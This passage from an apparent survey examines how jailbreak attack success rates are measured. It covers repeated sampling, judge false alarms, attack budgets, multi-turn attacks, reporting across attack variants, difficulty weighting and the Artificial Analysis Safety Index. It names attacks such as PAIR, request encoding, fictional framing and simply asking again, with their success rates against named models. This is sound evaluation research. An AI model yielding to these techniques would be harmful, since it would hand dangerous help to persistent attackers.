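To measure the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. Raising a request's chance of success from 0 to 2% barely changes the one-attempt ASR, but it gives that request a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

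When plain requests serve as a baseline for jailbreaks, both should get the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request for the jailbreaks and one for the plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, with very random sampling, the ASR reached 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

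The 0.83 is not exactly comparable to those scores, because it comes from a different judge and some of the requests were harmless. Still, the result makes it doubtful that most of the 17 methods do better than asking again.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a similar test with 50 requests from AdvBench, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of the three judges found a success against Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% with the list of refusal phrases, 80% with the trained classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the ASR at about 42%.

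If the true figure is 50% and every request is equally risky, each response has only a 0.7% chance of being harmful. A tester who tried each of the 50 requests once would then see no harmful responses 71% of the time. A perfect score from one attempt per request is therefore weak evidence about what a persistent user could obtain.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would report a success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

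The same paper shows that the number of attempts can change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that places the request in a fictional story had an ASR of 32% with one response per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, but it ran five searches and could use up to 25 responses per request. The researchers then allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, which left the rewriting attack with a single search. The story attack's ASR rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

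For the rewriting attack, the number of responses and the number of searches changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Each ASR also comes from one run on 50 requests. The revised test still doesn't equalise the resources the attacks use, because rewriting needs extra model calls to revise and check the prompts. The paper recommends reporting success at several budgets and giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack.

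ASR also depends on the model's settings and on whether the attack is a single message or a whole conversation. *Proprietary problems*, a 2026 report by Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with both kinds of attack. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR was 18.10% for single messages and 73.35% for conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Nova Lite's was 34.74 points lower for conversations, so it must have been at least 34.74% for single messages and at most 65.26% for conversations. Nova Lite therefore did worse than Gemini 3 Pro against single messages but better in conversations. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's ASR in conversations by 44.83 points, so a comparison that leaves out the model's settings may be as misleading as one that leaves out the attempts.

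### Reporting more than the best setting

Most attacks have several settings, and researchers often publish only the most successful combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that they list every combination they tried, with its ASR, and add two figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

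It is 0 if every combination works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one combination succeeded.

The researchers tested nine versions of PAIR and 36 versions of an attack that encodes the request, using 100 requests from HarmBench.

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
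| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly robust if only the most successful version of the encoding attack is counted, but 43% of the requests succeeded with at least one version, which matters to anyone defending the model.

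The mean ASR and the VSM both depend on which versions of an attack the researchers include. PAIR's nine versions use one, two or three rounds of revision. If only the three-round versions are counted, the mean ASR on Mistral-7B is 59%, and the VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore comes from including versions with fewer rounds.

Union Coverage also mixes the variety of the settings with the number of attempts, since 36 versions give each request 36 attempts. The researchers conclude that PAIR's three system prompts complement each other because they succeed on different requests. With three rounds, these prompts had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral-7B. If their successes were unrelated, at least one would work on

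1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93%

of the requests. The observed 88% is slightly lower, so chance alone could explain why they succeeded on different requests. Running the best version three times would show whether variety adds anything to repetition.

The same problem arises when a generated benchmark has several prompts per seed request and its maker counts a seed request as a success if any of its prompts succeeds. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of success, four prompts per seed request give an ASR of about 4%, and the 912 in the grid by Hossain and colleagues give almost 100%. ASRs counted this way are comparable only between benchmarks with the same number of prompts per seed request, or after drawing the same number of prompts at random for each seed request.

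### Scores that mix easy and hard prompts

On a graded benchmark, the overall ASR also depends on how many prompts the maker put in each level. With two levels and a share h of hard prompts,

overall ASR = (1 − h) × ASR on easy prompts + h × ASR on hard prompts.

The two models that changed places between DiagSafe's first set and its harder instruction tasks show the effect. With their unsafe rates on the two sets (9.5% and 20.9% for GLM-5.3, 5.8% and 47.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), their overall rates would be as follows:

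| Share of hard prompts | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| 12% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 31% (as in DiagSafe) | 13.1% | 18.8% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks safer than GLM-5.3 when hard prompts make up less than about 12% of the benchmark, and GLM-5.3 looks safer when they make up more, even though the models' responses are the same. The share of hard prompts in DiagSafe depends on how many prompts its makers generated and how many passed their checks, not on how often users or attackers write such prompts.

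The distortion can be worse when two models answer different mixes of easy and hard prompts. This can happen between editions of a benchmark, or in an adaptive test that reports plain averages. Suppose model C fails on 10% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, and model D fails on 15% and 50%, so C is safer at both levels. If 80% of C's prompts are hard and only 20% of D's are, C's overall ASR is 34% and D's is 22%, which makes C look less safe.

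Strata-Sword has a milder form of this problem. Half of its English prompts are at Level 3, compared with a third of its Chinese ones. Pooling all the prompts would give the five closed models an average ASR of 16.6% in English and 13.9% in Chinese, so they would seem safer in Chinese. Giving each level equal weight lowers the English figure to 12.1%, which makes them seem safer in English.

Benchmark makers should therefore publish the ASR for each level. If they also want a single score, they should choose the weights in advance and state them, so that others can apply different ones. Weights based on how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use would give the score a clear meaning, although few testers have that information.

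Reporting ASR by difficulty level makes each figure less precise because each level has fewer prompts. At an ASR of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points for 400 independent prompts and 9 for 100. Comparing models at every level therefore requires enough prompts in each level, from enough seed requests.

Differences in ASR between categories of harm can also be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a benchmark may contain much easier attacks for adult content than for hate speech. A higher ASR for adult content would then reflect the easier attacks, and developers might spend their effort on the wrong category. If the requests in each category came from real conversations with the model, the comparison would at least show where harmful responses are more likely in ordinary use.

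### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index illustrates how much depends on what a score is meant to estimate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced it in *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. The index combines five evaluations. FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA are based on public evaluations, and AA-Safety-Adversarial is the company's own.

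The index's adversarial prompts come from more than one source. The public benchmark *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 prompts written by experts, each with a harmless counterpart. AA-Safety-Adversarial applies common adversarial techniques to test whether models still refuse, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions. A high score can therefore support the claim that a model resists well-known techniques, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

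The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons and the abuse of children. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, including bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy. This makes the success criterion clearer, but it also means the index measures "safety" in a narrower sense.

The final score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything can't come first. Refusals get more weight, and how much more can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 92%. With an ordinary weighted average, the more helpful model leads by 92.7 to 90.3 if refusals count for 70% of the score, but the stricter one leads by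 96.1 to 92.9 if they count for 90%.

A model can therefore rank higher than another on the index and still have a higher attack success rate. Comparing resistance to jailbreaks requires the adversarial evaluation results on their own, but someone choosing a model for general use may prefer the combined score.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. The resulting scores are comparable for the index's purpose, which is to simulate a motivated attacker, even though a closed model's score can include the effect of filters around it. Such an attacker can download an open model and run it without filters.

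These attack success rates don't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, or how an open model would perform in a company's product that adds its own filters. A buyer with the second question should test the complete product.

### When a tester needs only examples

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a model can fail in a certain way and may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. This kind of red teaming doesn't aim to compare anything, and one verified harmful response is enough, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. A developer can study the example and work on a fix without knowing how often the failure occurs.

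FAR.AI's tests produced evidence of this kind along with their cost estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the tests found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, and that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. The developers of those models could act on this even if they disputed the dollar figures. Union Coverage is also useful in this way because it gives a defender a list of requests that need attention, though it is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

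The developer also needs comparable rates to claim that a fix has worked. If testers find 30 harmful responses in 1,000 attempts before the fix and 10 in 200 attempts afterwards, the count has fallen, but the failure rate has risen from 3% to 5%.
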